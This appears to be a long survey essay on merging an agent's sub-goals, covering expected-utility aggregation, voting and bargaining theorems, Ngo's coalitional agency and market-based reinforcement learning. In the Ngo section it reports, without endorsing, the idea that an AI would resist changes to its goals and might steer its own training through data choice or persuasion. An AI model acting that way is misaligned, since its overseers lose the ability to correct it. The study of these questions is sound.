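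*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends the condition along these lines. It also gives the standard objection that some preferences violate independence and still seem rational. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options.

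Garrabrant answers that the couple would refuse to pay the second cent. They chose Atlanta as part of a plan that was fair overall, and they stick to the plan even though California is no longer possible. Gustafsson's defence of expected utility excludes this kind of rule because the rule depends on unavailable options. The rule also requires a commitment, because Bob would rather break the plan as soon as the bad news arrives.

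Some readers thought the couple could be fair without giving up independence. One suggested treating "Atlanta after missing out on California" as a separate outcome from "Atlanta", with its own utility. This works, but if the value of living somewhere can depend on what might have happened instead, independence no longer rules out much. Another suggested that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which would leave both better off. Garrabrant replied that he was assuming a decision too big for efficient compensation.

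The second reader also objected that Garrabrant's rule describes how a couple makes decisions, not what the couple prefers. That distinction is clear enough for two people, who have preferences of their own, but less clear for a mind made of sub-agents, because its preferences may just be the results of such a rule.

### When the parts disagree about the facts

So far Alice and Bob have agreed about probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that Harsanyi's theorem assumes this agreement and fails without it.

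The economist Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that this kind of merging fails when the agents' beliefs differ. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the next cake will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green, and Bob thinks the reverse. Some bets on the colour change only Alice's share. Bob doesn't care about these, so under the Pareto condition the merged agent must rank them as Alice does, which requires it to give red a 90% chance. But bets that change only Bob's share require it to give red a 10% chance, so the merged agent can't satisfy the condition for both kinds of bet.

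Mongin's general result is that when the parts differ enough in both beliefs and utilities, no expected utility maximiser can meet the full Pareto condition. A weaker condition requires the merged agent to follow the parts only when both strictly prefer the same option. This still allows one kind of merger, in which the new agent copies one part's beliefs and goals and ignores the other's.

### Influence as the stake in a bet

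*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) avoids this result by giving up the single set of probabilities. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who again hold opposite views about its colour. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole cake. Neither cares what colour it is.

Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own probabilities. No robot with fixed weights can match this. If one person's weight is more than twice the other's, the robot always gives that person the whole cake. If the weights are closer than that, it always splits the cake.

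Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy has to do two things. It must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the agent has since observed:

new w₁ : new w₂ = w₁p₁ : w₂p₂

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and she gives some event a probability of 0.8 while he gives it 0.2. The weights become 4 to 1 in her favour if the event happens and 4 to 1 in his if it doesn't. With square-root utilities, the favoured party then gets about 94% of the cake. By their own forecasts, Alice and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for a guaranteed even split. When the parties share the same beliefs, the weights never change and the policy maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum.

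*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a small agent that works this way. It moved around a grid with two goals, one for each party. The first party believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing. In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards the second party's goal, but after eight moves it turned and went to the first party's. The second party had given eight straight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the balance of weights had shifted towards the first party by a factor of about six.

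In another run the first move went wrong. The first party had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero. Weights are updated by multiplication, so it stayed at zero, and the agent pursued the second party's goal from then on.

The experiment confirms that the agent behaves as the mathematics predicts, though only in one simple environment. It also shows when a party might want to quit. At each point in the first run, Desai and colleagues estimated the second party's expected reward by simulating what that party expected to happen next. The estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. The loser of a coin toss has the same reason to break a deal, but here a party can lose influence with every new observation. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach relies on the parties upholding the contract after it has settled their bets.

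Critch (2017) lists other limits in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. An agent that only served Alice would also be Pareto-optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights, and neither will accept less than it could get alone. The theory also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should try to learn from him before betting against him, perhaps by giving up some of her weight in exchange for what he knows. Sub-agents with the same senses and memory could often settle their disagreements by sharing evidence, and their weights would then shift much less than those of two strangers.

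### A mind whose priorities move

A mind whose parts bet their influence in this way is at least hard to exploit. Suppose Alice and Bob each have some cake and value it linearly. An outsider charges Alice 8 slices for a ticket that pays 10 if the next cake is red, and charges Bob 8 for a ticket that pays 10 if it is green. Each thinks the ticket is worth 9, but the outsider collects 16 slices and pays out only 10 whatever the colour. If Alice and Bob had already made every bet they both wanted with each other, they would not both accept, because they could have made any such pair of bets between themselves and kept the outsider's profit of 6 slices.

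The mind also takes every sure gain, as judged by its parts' own beliefs. But Alice and Bob can't both be right about the colour, and they agree to the bet only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. In the robot example, if the true chance of red is between one third and two thirds, both would do better on average with an even split. At 50%, the bet gives each of them an average of 15, while an even split gives each 20.

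Whether the mind maximises a single expected utility depends on how one describes it. Critch shows that it makes the same choices as an agent that is unsure whether Alice or Bob is right about both how the world works and which goals to pursue. This agent's preferences stay fixed while it learns which of them is right. Critch admits that the description is unnatural, since the colour of a cake is no evidence about whose goals matter. He suggests, though, that a person whose mind worked this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

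Such a mind seems unified enough to count as one agent as long as its parts keep to the rule, because a single policy, fixed at the start, governs everything it does. But it has no constant exchange rate between its goals, so someone who studied its choices in January and again in June might infer two different utility functions and conclude that its values had changed.

The policy can also be a poor design for a mind that needs all its goals met. A household robot that followed it might let the plants die because the plant-watering part had been wrong about the weather. Its designer could limit how far the weights move, but then the parts would have to give up some bets they both wanted to make.

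## A parliament of goals: sharing control when sub-agents can misreport

A merged agent can take a weighted sum of its parts' utilities only if it knows those utilities. So far we have assumed that the parts know what each other want. If the agent can learn what a part wants only by asking it, the part may gain by exaggerating.

The household robot's floor and plant sub-agents have 12 hours to divide between their separate goals. If both report honestly, the split with the highest total reported value gives the floors 7 hours and the plants 5. If the plant sub-agent claims to care five times as much as it does, the same rule gives the plants 7 hours and the floors 5. Larger claims bring its share closer to 8 hours, the most it wants. The floor sub-agent can exaggerate too, and then the split depends on which one makes the larger claim.

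The robot could put every report on a scale from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, but a sub-agent can still gain by lying about the options in between. Suppose the robot must choose between a day of cleaning, a day of gardening and a mixed day. Each sub-agent values its own kind of day at 1, the other's at 0 and the mixed day at 0.7. The floor sub-agent has a weight of 0.55 and the plant sub-agent 0.45. With honest reports, the weighted totals are 0.55 for cleaning, 0.45 for gardening and 0.7 for the mixed day, so the robot chooses the mixed day. If the floor sub-agent instead reports 0 for the mixed day, that option's total falls to 0.315 and the robot cleans all day.

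### Voting and honest ballots

The robot could ignore strength of feeling and ask only for rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this has problems of its own, even when everybody is honest. He considered rules that combine the voters' rankings into one group ranking, and asked four things of them:

- The group ranking is complete and transitive, whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
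- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. The majority vote among Play, Eat and Sleep fails the first because it produces a cycle.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if a voting rule doesn't use chance and at least three options can win, then either one voter always gets its way or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting. Suppose 45 delegates want the robot to clean floors, 40 want it to water plants and 15 want it to wash windows. If the option with the most votes wins, honest voting selects floors. But if the window delegates prefer plants to floors, they can pretend that plants are their favourite, and plants will win by 55 to 45.

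Drawing one ballot at random removes this temptation to misreport. A ballot matters only if the robot draws it, so each delegate should name its true favourite. Gibbard showed in 1977 that if a rule always rewards honesty and never selects an option that everyone likes less than another, it must be a lottery over which voter decides. But such a lottery would never choose the robot's mixed day, because neither sub-agent ranks it first.

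### Trade between parts with secrets

Payments discourage exaggeration, so parts that can pay each other might do better than parts that only vote. But the earlier deal between the reading part and the music part is harder to reach if neither knows how much the other values quiet or music.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller whose private values for one indivisible good are independent and fall in overlapping ranges. The textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that if both trade voluntarily and nobody subsidises them, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

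In the standard example, each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Let v be the value of quiet to the reading part and c the value of music to the music part. If they traded whenever v was greater than c, their average gain would be

∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵛ (v − c) dc dv = 1/6

Suppose each part names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the reading part's offer is at least as high as the music part's demand. The reading part has a reason to offer less than v, and the music part to ask for more than c. In the best stable pattern of behaviour for the two together, the reading part offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the music part asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.4, the offer is about 0.48 and the demand about 0.52, so the music stays on even though quiet is worth more.

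Their average gain is 9/64, about 84% of 1/6, and no honest procedure can do better. If a mediator asked for the true values and applied the same rule, neither part would gain by lying. But if the mediator promised to arrange every worthwhile trade, the parts would have a reason to lie again.

Secrecy can also delay agreement. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), large language models bargained over supply contracts while holding private information. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before counting delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gains to delay.

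According to the textbook section, the theorem can fail when quantities are continuous, so parts that divide an afternoon by the minute may do better than parts that compete for all of it. *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* explains that the loss from strategic behaviour shrinks towards zero as the number of traders grows. This would help a mind with thousands of small parts more than one with a few large goals.

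### Whether a part can keep a secret

All these results about lying depend on the parts having private information, and parts of one mind may have very little. The robot's designer could read the plant sub-agent's goal directly from memory. The parts also share a history, so if the reading part claims to be desperate for quiet, the others may remember that it read happily through last night's music. Such correlated information is another exception to Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because a mediator can check one party's report against what another knows.

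On the other hand, parts that share a body may not understand each other. Most of Minsky's agents, for instance, can't read one another. But a part that no other part understands can still report accurately. For it to misreport strategically, its reports must also depend on what they gain it.

Misreporting doesn't require planning. Suppose a learning process strengthens whichever parts win control of the body. Parts that happen to overstate their needs will win more often and become stronger, even if none of them has a concept of lying. The theorems therefore seem most relevant to minds whose parts are sophisticated, or whose training rewards parts for winning.

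### Ngo's coalition

Richard Ngo's theory of coalitional agency is about agents made of sophisticated parts. His earlier post on it, *Coalitional agency*, began with the question of what happens to an AI's goals as it becomes more intelligent. Ngo had argued that its goals would become more systematic, until it cared only about something very simple, such as filling the universe with copies of one tiny shape. An AI that wanted to keep its existing goals would resist this change.

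But it couldn't simply freeze them, because its concepts would change as it learned. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is to get to heaven, and who then discovers that there are no souls and no heaven. The believer could drop the goal or replace it with a related one, such as avoiding torture while alive. To describe how a mind balances these pressures, Ngo makes three assumptions:

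- Each goal acts like a sub-agent that pursues its own interests and understands its situation.
- The mind also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others over how they change.
- Outside incentives don't dominate the mind's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

Ngo acknowledges that all three are open to doubt. The idea that parts of a mind understand their situation is speculative, and he finds it more plausible for a broad worldview than for a low-level skill. Training may also change an AI's goals without its consent, though he expects AIs will eventually be able to influence this, for example by choosing their own training data or persuading people to train them differently.

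It is also unclear what would make an agreement binding. An intelligent mind may face strong pressure to break a promise made by a much more ignorant version of itself. Ngo tentatively answers that a mind that breaks its predecessors' promises has no reason to expect its successors to keep its own. This gives it a reason to keep promises that require little sacrifice. Ngo expects most promises to be of this kind, since the later self has more resources. The argument seems much weaker for a promise that turns out to be disastrous.

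In March 2025 Ngo described how such a coalition might make decisions. Its members can't foresee every choice they will face, so he suggests they bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. The procedures should be incentive-compatible, like "I cut, you choose". If Alice cuts a plain cake and Bob takes the piece he prefers, Alice does best to cut it evenly, and nobody has to ask how much she wants cake. For a whole mind, Ngo suggests prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to decide between values.

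A prediction market sells shares that pay 1 if some event happens. If a share in rain costs 0.6, a part that thinks the chance of rain is 80% expects to make 0.2 on each share, so it buys and pushes the price up. A part that is often wrong loses money, and with it the power to move prices. If the mind instead averaged its parts' forecasts and gave more weight to confident ones, any part could gain influence by sounding sure. The market works less well when a part cares how the mind will act on the price. The plant sub-agent might accept a small loss betting against rain if that persuaded the robot to water the garden.

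### Auctions for plans

Ngo thinks that choosing a plan needs a different procedure, because a plan works only if someone coordinates all its steps. He suggests an auction like the one that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use to construct what they call a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. This is an agent that can't work out all the consequences of what it knows, but learns from a long series of decisions that each bring a reward between 0 and 1. Inside it are many small programs called hypotheses. Each recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent then proceeds as follows:

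1. It runs a sealed-bid auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has.
2. It follows the highest bidder's recommendation.
3. It takes the bid from the winner's wealth and adds the reward that the recommendation actually earned.
4. It gives the hypotheses small allowances, so that even one that has lost everything eventually gets another chance. The total per round shrinks towards zero.

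A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, and soon can't afford to bid. The general definition of a BRIA has two conditions. In the long run, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. It must also have a reason to keep rejecting any hypothesis that promises more than the agent itself expects. The reason is the hypothesis's record in tests,

Σ (rₜ − hₜ)

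where rₜ is the reward it earned in round t and hₜ is the reward it promised. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis for ever only if this sum falls without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment and a payment equal to some distant binary digit of π. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to value them at 0.5 and takes the fixed payment only when it is more than 0.5. More generally, if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, it learns to earn at least that much on average. It may lose money while it learns, but nobody can keep taking its money forever.

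Ngo likes this design because no sensible bidder promises more than it expects to earn. A bidder may still gain by promising too little. If the best rival bids 0.5, a part whose plan is worth 0.8 could bid 0.51 and keep the difference. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory limits this when the set of hypotheses is rich enough, because a rival with nearly the same plan can bid 0.79 and win. A mind with only a few large parts might not contain such a rival.

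The auction also requires the sub-agents to agree on what counts as a reward. The floor and plant sub-agents don't, so the robot would have to settle that question before running the auction. Ngo proposes voting on it, because no later event can prove a value right the way rain can prove a forecast right.

### The moral parliament

The voting system he has in mind comes from Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They ask how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. They propose imagining a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is.

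For example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives a 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to the view that pigs also matter but clams don't, which favours the linguine, and 10% to the view that all animals matter, which favours the curry. The other 20% goes to a strict ban on pork, which allows the linguine or the curry. She would eat the pie if she followed the most likely theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, because none of the delegates strongly objects to it.

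Their preferred rule is *proportional chances voting*, which Ngo calls random-ballot voting. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A theory can't gain seats by claiming that the stakes are enormous, so the rule avoids the exaggeration that distorts a weighted sum. A delegate can still act on the stakes by conceding votes it cares little about in exchange for support on those it cares about a lot.

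Negotiation can lead to a compromise that a simple lottery would not produce. Suppose the robot's parliament has one delegate for cleaning and one for gardening, who value the three kinds of day as before. If each votes for its favourite, each has an equal chance of getting 1 or 0, so each has an expected utility of 0.5. If both vote for the mixed day, each gets 0.7. The table lists the cleaning delegate's expected utility first.

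| | Gardening delegate votes for gardening | Gardening delegate votes for the mixed day |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning delegate votes for cleaning | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.85 and 0.35 |
| Cleaning delegate votes for the mixed day | 0.35 and 0.85 | 0.7 and 0.7 |

Each delegate does better by voting for its favourite whatever the other does, so the deal will hold only if they can commit to it. An open ballot could make that possible if the delegates meet often and can punish anyone who breaks a promise.

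Random ballots also protect minorities. If cleaning had 60 delegates and gardening had 40, cleaning would win every majority vote and have no reason to compromise. Under a random ballot, cleaning's expected payoff is only 0.6 and gardening's is 0.4, so both gain from the mixed day.

### Extreme opening positions

Ngo points out that a delegate can exploit this rule by starting from an extreme position to win concessions. Suppose the delegates can vary the mixed day, making it worth x to cleaning and 1.4 − x to gardening. If they expect 0.5 each without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution gives them 0.7 each.

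Now suppose the gardening delegate announces that it will vote to turn the living room into a flowerbed, which is worth 0.8 to gardening and −1 to cleaning. Without a deal, cleaning now expects 0 and gardening 0.4. The Nash solution maximises

(x − 0)(1.4 − x − 0.4) = x(1 − x)

so cleaning gets 0.5 and gardening gets 0.9. The gardening delegate gains 0.2 by naming an option it likes less than its real favourite, and if nobody can see what it really wants, nobody can tell whether it is bluffing. The cleaning delegate could reply with a threat that is just as bad for gardening. The two would then agree on 0.7 each again, but if their talks broke down, each would expect −0.1 instead of 0.5.

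Newberry and Ord avoid some problems of this kind by deceiving the delegates, who negotiate as though a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. This keeps the incentive to compromise and prevents an option with hardly any support from winning by luck. Newberry and Ord say that real politicians would notice, but that one can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. The trick works for a person who uses the parliament as a thought experiment, but it wouldn't work for a mind that really contained sub-agents able to learn from past votes.

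Their parliament can also cycle among options, as Play, Eat and Sleep did, if it votes on two at a time. A series of separate votes can therefore leave every delegate worse off than another series would have. A single vote covering the person's whole life would avoid this problem, but nobody could carry it out. Newberry and Ord settle for using the parliament on important decisions with fairly clear options.

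When goals compete for something divisible, the mind may not need a vote. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their money between charities in proportion to how probable they find the theories that recommend each one. According to the paper, philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

### Stable goals and unnecessary parts

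The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen has objected that a coalitional mind may not keep stable goals. The robot's parliament, for example, might choose cleaning on Monday and gardening on Tuesday because it drew different ballots, or change its priorities permanently when one delegate found a better threat. Ngo accepts some change, since he wants goals to develop as a mind's concepts do. But he also wants coalitions to protect existing goals, and he hasn't shown that bargaining would allow this development while preventing changes like the robot's.

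Another critic thought that coalitions would tend to collapse, because the members could pick a leader at random and obey it, making the mind an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Ngo replied that this would waste the gains from compromise. He is right about the robot's parliament, where a random leader gives each delegate 0.5 on average and the mixed day gives 0.7. But when two parts simply want as much cake as possible, no division gives them both more than a coin toss would on average. Ngo also observed that countries often fall into dictatorship but that other countries then tend to overtake them. This argument relies on competition, so it doesn't explain what would keep a mind without rivals from collapsing.

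The same critic doubted that capable agents need sub-agents and, like Arbital, gave chess programs as an example. Where biology does produce a colony, as in the Portuguese man o' war, the members work together so closely that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. Ngo answered that separate parts are useful when an agent can't calculate everything. One part may come up with a clever plan that another can't criticise in detail but expects, from experience, to fail. He agreed that a coalition would be no different from a single ideal planner if the agent planned perfectly, but thought even highly superhuman agents would fall short of that.

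Vladimir Nesov argued that coalitional agency unnecessarily restricts how agents work. An ordinary agent could listen to others, commit in advance to use what they tell it, and end up acting as their coalition would want. Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the idea of a company because individuals could make all the same contracts. A company's employment policy affects everyone in it, and people fight over that policy in ways that are hard to understand one contract at a time. Nesov replied that companies may be useful to study, but one shouldn't define an individual as a company. His point is stronger against the claim that every agent is a coalition than against the claim that coalitions are a good way to describe some agents.

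Sub-agents may also overlap. A wish to be fit and a wish to look good might depend on mostly the same beliefs and habits. If each has its own vote, those shared components count twice. Ngo defines a sub-agent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, and accepts that a stricter standard of consistency would produce smaller clusters. The number of voters therefore depends on the standard. Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids this problem because it assigns seats in proportion to probability. If a theory with a 90% probability and 90 seats is split into ten equally likely versions, each version gets 9 seats and the total stays the same. Goals don't have probabilities, so a mind would need some other way to assign their votes.

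### Weak parts and strong parts

*Coalitional agency* also claims that even "dumb" sub-agents, if they secure significant influence early enough, can keep it as others become very intelligent. Ngo says his childhood goals still affect his behaviour in this way. If this is right, an early goal of respecting people might survive in an AI that later became much more capable.

The closest experimental evidence comes from bargaining between language models. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in groups of up to ten. The models divided items, negotiated treaties or decided which shared projects to fund. The paper appeared in July 2026 at *New Frontiers in Game-Theoretic Learning*, a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

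More capable models made the group's outcomes more efficient, but they also took more from weaker models. Among current leading models, play shifted from fair to exploitative as capability rose. However, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that more capability didn't always bring better results when competition was intense, and that more time to reason didn't reliably help models bargain.

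The rules of the game also mattered, as treaty negotiations were more robust to gaps in capability than the other two games. This result may depend on how it is measured, because an earlier thesis version, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), found some of the strongest signs of exploitation in diplomatic accords. In the thesis's preliminary games with more than two players, capable models sometimes increased their advantage by forming coalitions.

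These results are evidence against the idea that a weak sub-agent could protect its interests if it had to keep renegotiating. They are weaker evidence about influence it has already secured. The study also used separate models that shared neither computation nor a body, whereas parts of one mind might know each other's wants or depend on each other to function. A closer test would give weak parts a guaranteed share of control and see whether stronger parts could persuade them to give it up.

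Bargaining skill is also partly separate from general ability. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models can usually tell what the other side values but rarely use this to their advantage. Opening offers affected the outcome more, which fits Ngo's worry about extreme starting positions. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized model that had practised bargaining obtained more than twice the gains of much larger models. Similar practice might protect a weak sub-agent, unless the stronger ones got it too.

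## Programs whose parts buy and sell the right to act

The bargainers in those experiments were separate language models. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have also built single programs whose parts buy and sell the right to act, using money that exists only inside the program. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh trace these designs from John Holland's early work to recent ones such as the BRIA, which holds an auction among hypotheses.

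The market is meant to solve *credit assignment*, the problem of deciding which parts deserve credit for a reward. This problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards instead of instructions. Suppose the household robot earns a reward when a plant gets water. The part that tilts the watering can acts last, but tilting an empty can would have done nothing, so the part that filled the can should get some of the credit.

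### The bucket brigade

Holland's 1985 solution was a payment rule called the bucket brigade, which Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber describe in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. The program contains many simple rules, each with a condition, an action and a stock of money. At each step, the rules whose conditions fit the situation bid to act. The highest bidders act and pay their bids to the rules that set up the situation one step earlier. New rules replace those that run out of money.

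Suppose one agent fills the can, a second carries it and a third pours. They bid 2, 5 and 8 for their turns, and pouring earns a reward of 10. The first agent has no predecessor, so it pays the program itself.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the can | 2 | 5 from the carrier | 3 |
| Carries it | 5 | 8 from the pourer | 3 |
| Pours | 8 | 10 as the reward | 2 |

The agent that fills the can receives none of the reward directly, but it profits because the carrier will pay 5 for a full can. If the first agent had spilled the water, the carrier would not have bid, and it would have lost 2. Each agent deals only with its neighbours in the chain, and no central part has to work out what each agent contributed.

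The profits also leave room for competition. A second carrying agent could bid 6, take over the job and still make 2. If enough rivals appear at every step, all three bids rise towards 10 and the profits shrink towards zero. The price of a full can then equals the reward it leads to.

### Property rights and sound money

Holland's program did not conserve money, so it could create money out of nothing. This undermines the scheme, because an agent's wealth is supposed to measure how much it has contributed. According to Kwee and colleagues, who include Jürgen Schmidhuber, Schmidhuber described the first systems to conserve money in 1987. But agents in those systems could still take money from each other and use it in ways that did not help the program as a whole.

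Eric Baum's Hayek Machine closed this gap with property rights. Caton (2025), in *Hayek and the Machines*, places it among several computational models that drew on Friedrich Hayek's economics. One agent at a time owns the right to act on the world. It buys this right from the previous owner, acts, collects any reward and sells the right to the next bidder. An owner that makes the situation worse must sell for less than it paid, so agents can make money only by earning the reward directly or by leaving the world in a state that is worth more to the next owner.

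Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, lists three effects of this price mechanism: the price of using an agent comes to estimate the reward it will bring, the agent with the highest estimate acts next, and a new agent can enter only if it expects to do better than its direct competitors.

Kwee and colleagues explain how agents enter and leave. An agent can create children once its wealth passes a threshold, which they set at 1,000. It gives each child some starting money and takes a share of the child's profits. A child's rule may be random, a copy of its parent's or a mutation of it. Early versions of the machine charged every agent a small regular tax and deleted those that ran out of money. A later version, Hayek4, deleted agents that had done nothing for about 100 tasks.

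Baum tested the machine on Blocks World, a simulated table with stacks of coloured blocks. The machine had to copy a target stack by moving one block at a time, which often meant taking a stack apart to reach a block near the bottom. It also had to discover from its rewards that copying the stack was the goal. By 1999, it could solve such problems efficiently whatever their size, with help from intermediate rewards and some simple ready-made features (Baum 1999, *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*).

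Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, started with agents made of random computer code. The economy that evolved from these agents learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with target stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods failed on stacks of more than 8. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

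### An attempt to rebuild the machine

Kwee and colleagues had difficulty reproducing Hayek4 and wrote that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art". Baum and Durdanovic had reported five rules that could together copy stacks of any height. When Kwee and colleagues put these rules into their program by hand, it was copying stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 tasks. But when the program had to find its own rules, it usually stopped improving at stacks of 5.

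This suggests that property rights and conserved money were not enough to make such an economy work reliably. It doesn't refute the original result, because the rebuilt program differed in several ways. For instance, each agent had one rule instead of several, and the reward no longer grew with the size of the task.

One test points to a possible cause. Kwee and colleagues started with the five working rules and let agents have children but turned mutation off, and progress slowed sharply. New agents in Hayek4 always won because they bid slightly more than existing agents, and this probably kept interrupting a team that already worked.

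The rebuilt machine did better on a small maze. Two places in the maze looked identical but required opposite moves, so the program had to remember which side it had come from, using a single bit of memory. After about 1,000 attempts, it had learned to set the bit before it reached either place. The population had grown to 1,000 or more agents, but only 8 remained at the end. Their bids had all converged to 100, the reward for reaching the food, just as competition among the watering agents would push their bids towards 10.

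### An auction with a proof

Baum had noticed informally that each agent should bid the total future reward that would follow if it acted now and the best agents acted afterwards. If every agent does this, the highest bidder is always the best one to act, so the program as a whole behaves optimally. Nobody had proved that self-interested agents would bid this way.

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, designed an auction to encourage it. The winner pays only the second-highest bid, which normally makes honest bidding the best strategy. Its profit is

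r + γb′ − p

where r is the reward for its own action, b′ is the highest bid at the next step, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less, and p is the second-highest bid at the current step.

The design can create money, a flaw that would have worried Baum. If the winner bids 100 and the runner-up bids 7, the winner pays 7, but the formula credits the previous owner with 100, so 93 is created. Since the winner pays nothing extra for an absurd bid, it can make an earlier step look far more valuable than it is. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble, and they prevent it by including at least two copies of every agent. The copies value each turn equally, so if both bid honestly, the second-highest bid equals the highest and no money is created.

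They prove that honest bidding is then a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own bid while the others keep theirs. The proof doesn't show that learning agents will reach this equilibrium, and there can be bad equilibria too. Suppose one agent's turn is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but they bid 100 and 0. The worse agent wins and pays nothing, while the better one would have to pay 100 to take over, so neither gains by changing its bid. Adding copies doesn't strictly rule this out, since a copy would also have to pay 100 to win, but it increases competition while the agents learn.

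In one experiment, the program had to move from left to right along a line of positions to collect a reward at the far end. When the program credited sellers with the highest bid but charged buyers only the second-highest, the agent for moving left learned to bid more than the agent for moving right. This bubble in bids appeared even when each agent had a copy, because bids varied randomly and the two copies' bids rarely matched exactly. The best version also had copies, but it used the second-highest bid for both buyers and sellers, so money was always conserved.

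### Economy of Minds

In Chang's program, the agents were small neural networks that learned how to bid. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a market from language-model agents instead. All the agents use the same model, which training never changes, and they differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each agent has one prompt for deciding whether to take part at a given moment and another for what to do if it wins.

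The program runs as follows:

1. Every agent reads the current state of the task and decides whether it is eligible to act.
2. The eligible agent with the highest bid acts. It pays its bid to the previous winner and keeps any reward.
3. Every so often, each agent pays rent. The program deletes agents that have run out of money.
4. New agents replace them. Some are mutations of the richest agent, with small changes to its prompt. Others are corrected versions of agents that failed.

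When a newcomer first becomes eligible, a rule permanently sets its bid slightly above the highest rival bid. This guarantees the newcomer one trial, and it will keep winning against the same rivals for as long as it can pay. Suppose the best rival bids 5, and a newcomer starts with 10 units of money and gets a bid of 5.1. If the next agent pays 8 for the result of its work, the newcomer gains 2.9 each time. If the next agent pays only 4, the newcomer loses 1.1 each time and is bankrupt after ten wins.

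Bids can therefore approach the right level even though no agent adjusts its own. Agents that bid too much go bankrupt. Those that bid too little get rich and have children, which enter with higher bids and take their work. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid b in a recurring situation ends up in the range

V − ε ≤ b ≤ V

where V is the value of the best possible agent in that situation and ε is the most that a newcomer can add to a rival's bid. The proof assumes that payoffs are stable and that there is always some chance of a nearly ideal newcomer. They also tried letting the language model set the bids, giving every agent the same bid and making bids proportional to wealth, but the fixed rule worked best.

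Qi and colleagues describe the result as coordination without central control. No central controller picks which agent acts at each step, but the designers still made many of the important choices. They gave the first agents roles such as planner, executor and verifier. In the science task, an agent could not act directly after another with the same role, and in a programming task, only one kind of agent could bid near the end.

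### Results on five tasks

Qi and colleagues tested the system on competition mathematics, questions about company filings, open-ended science questions, the design of computations for an AI chip, and a program for moving data cheaply between cloud regions. Most of the agents could do only part of a task. In the test on company filings, for example, each agent could use only one of four tools.

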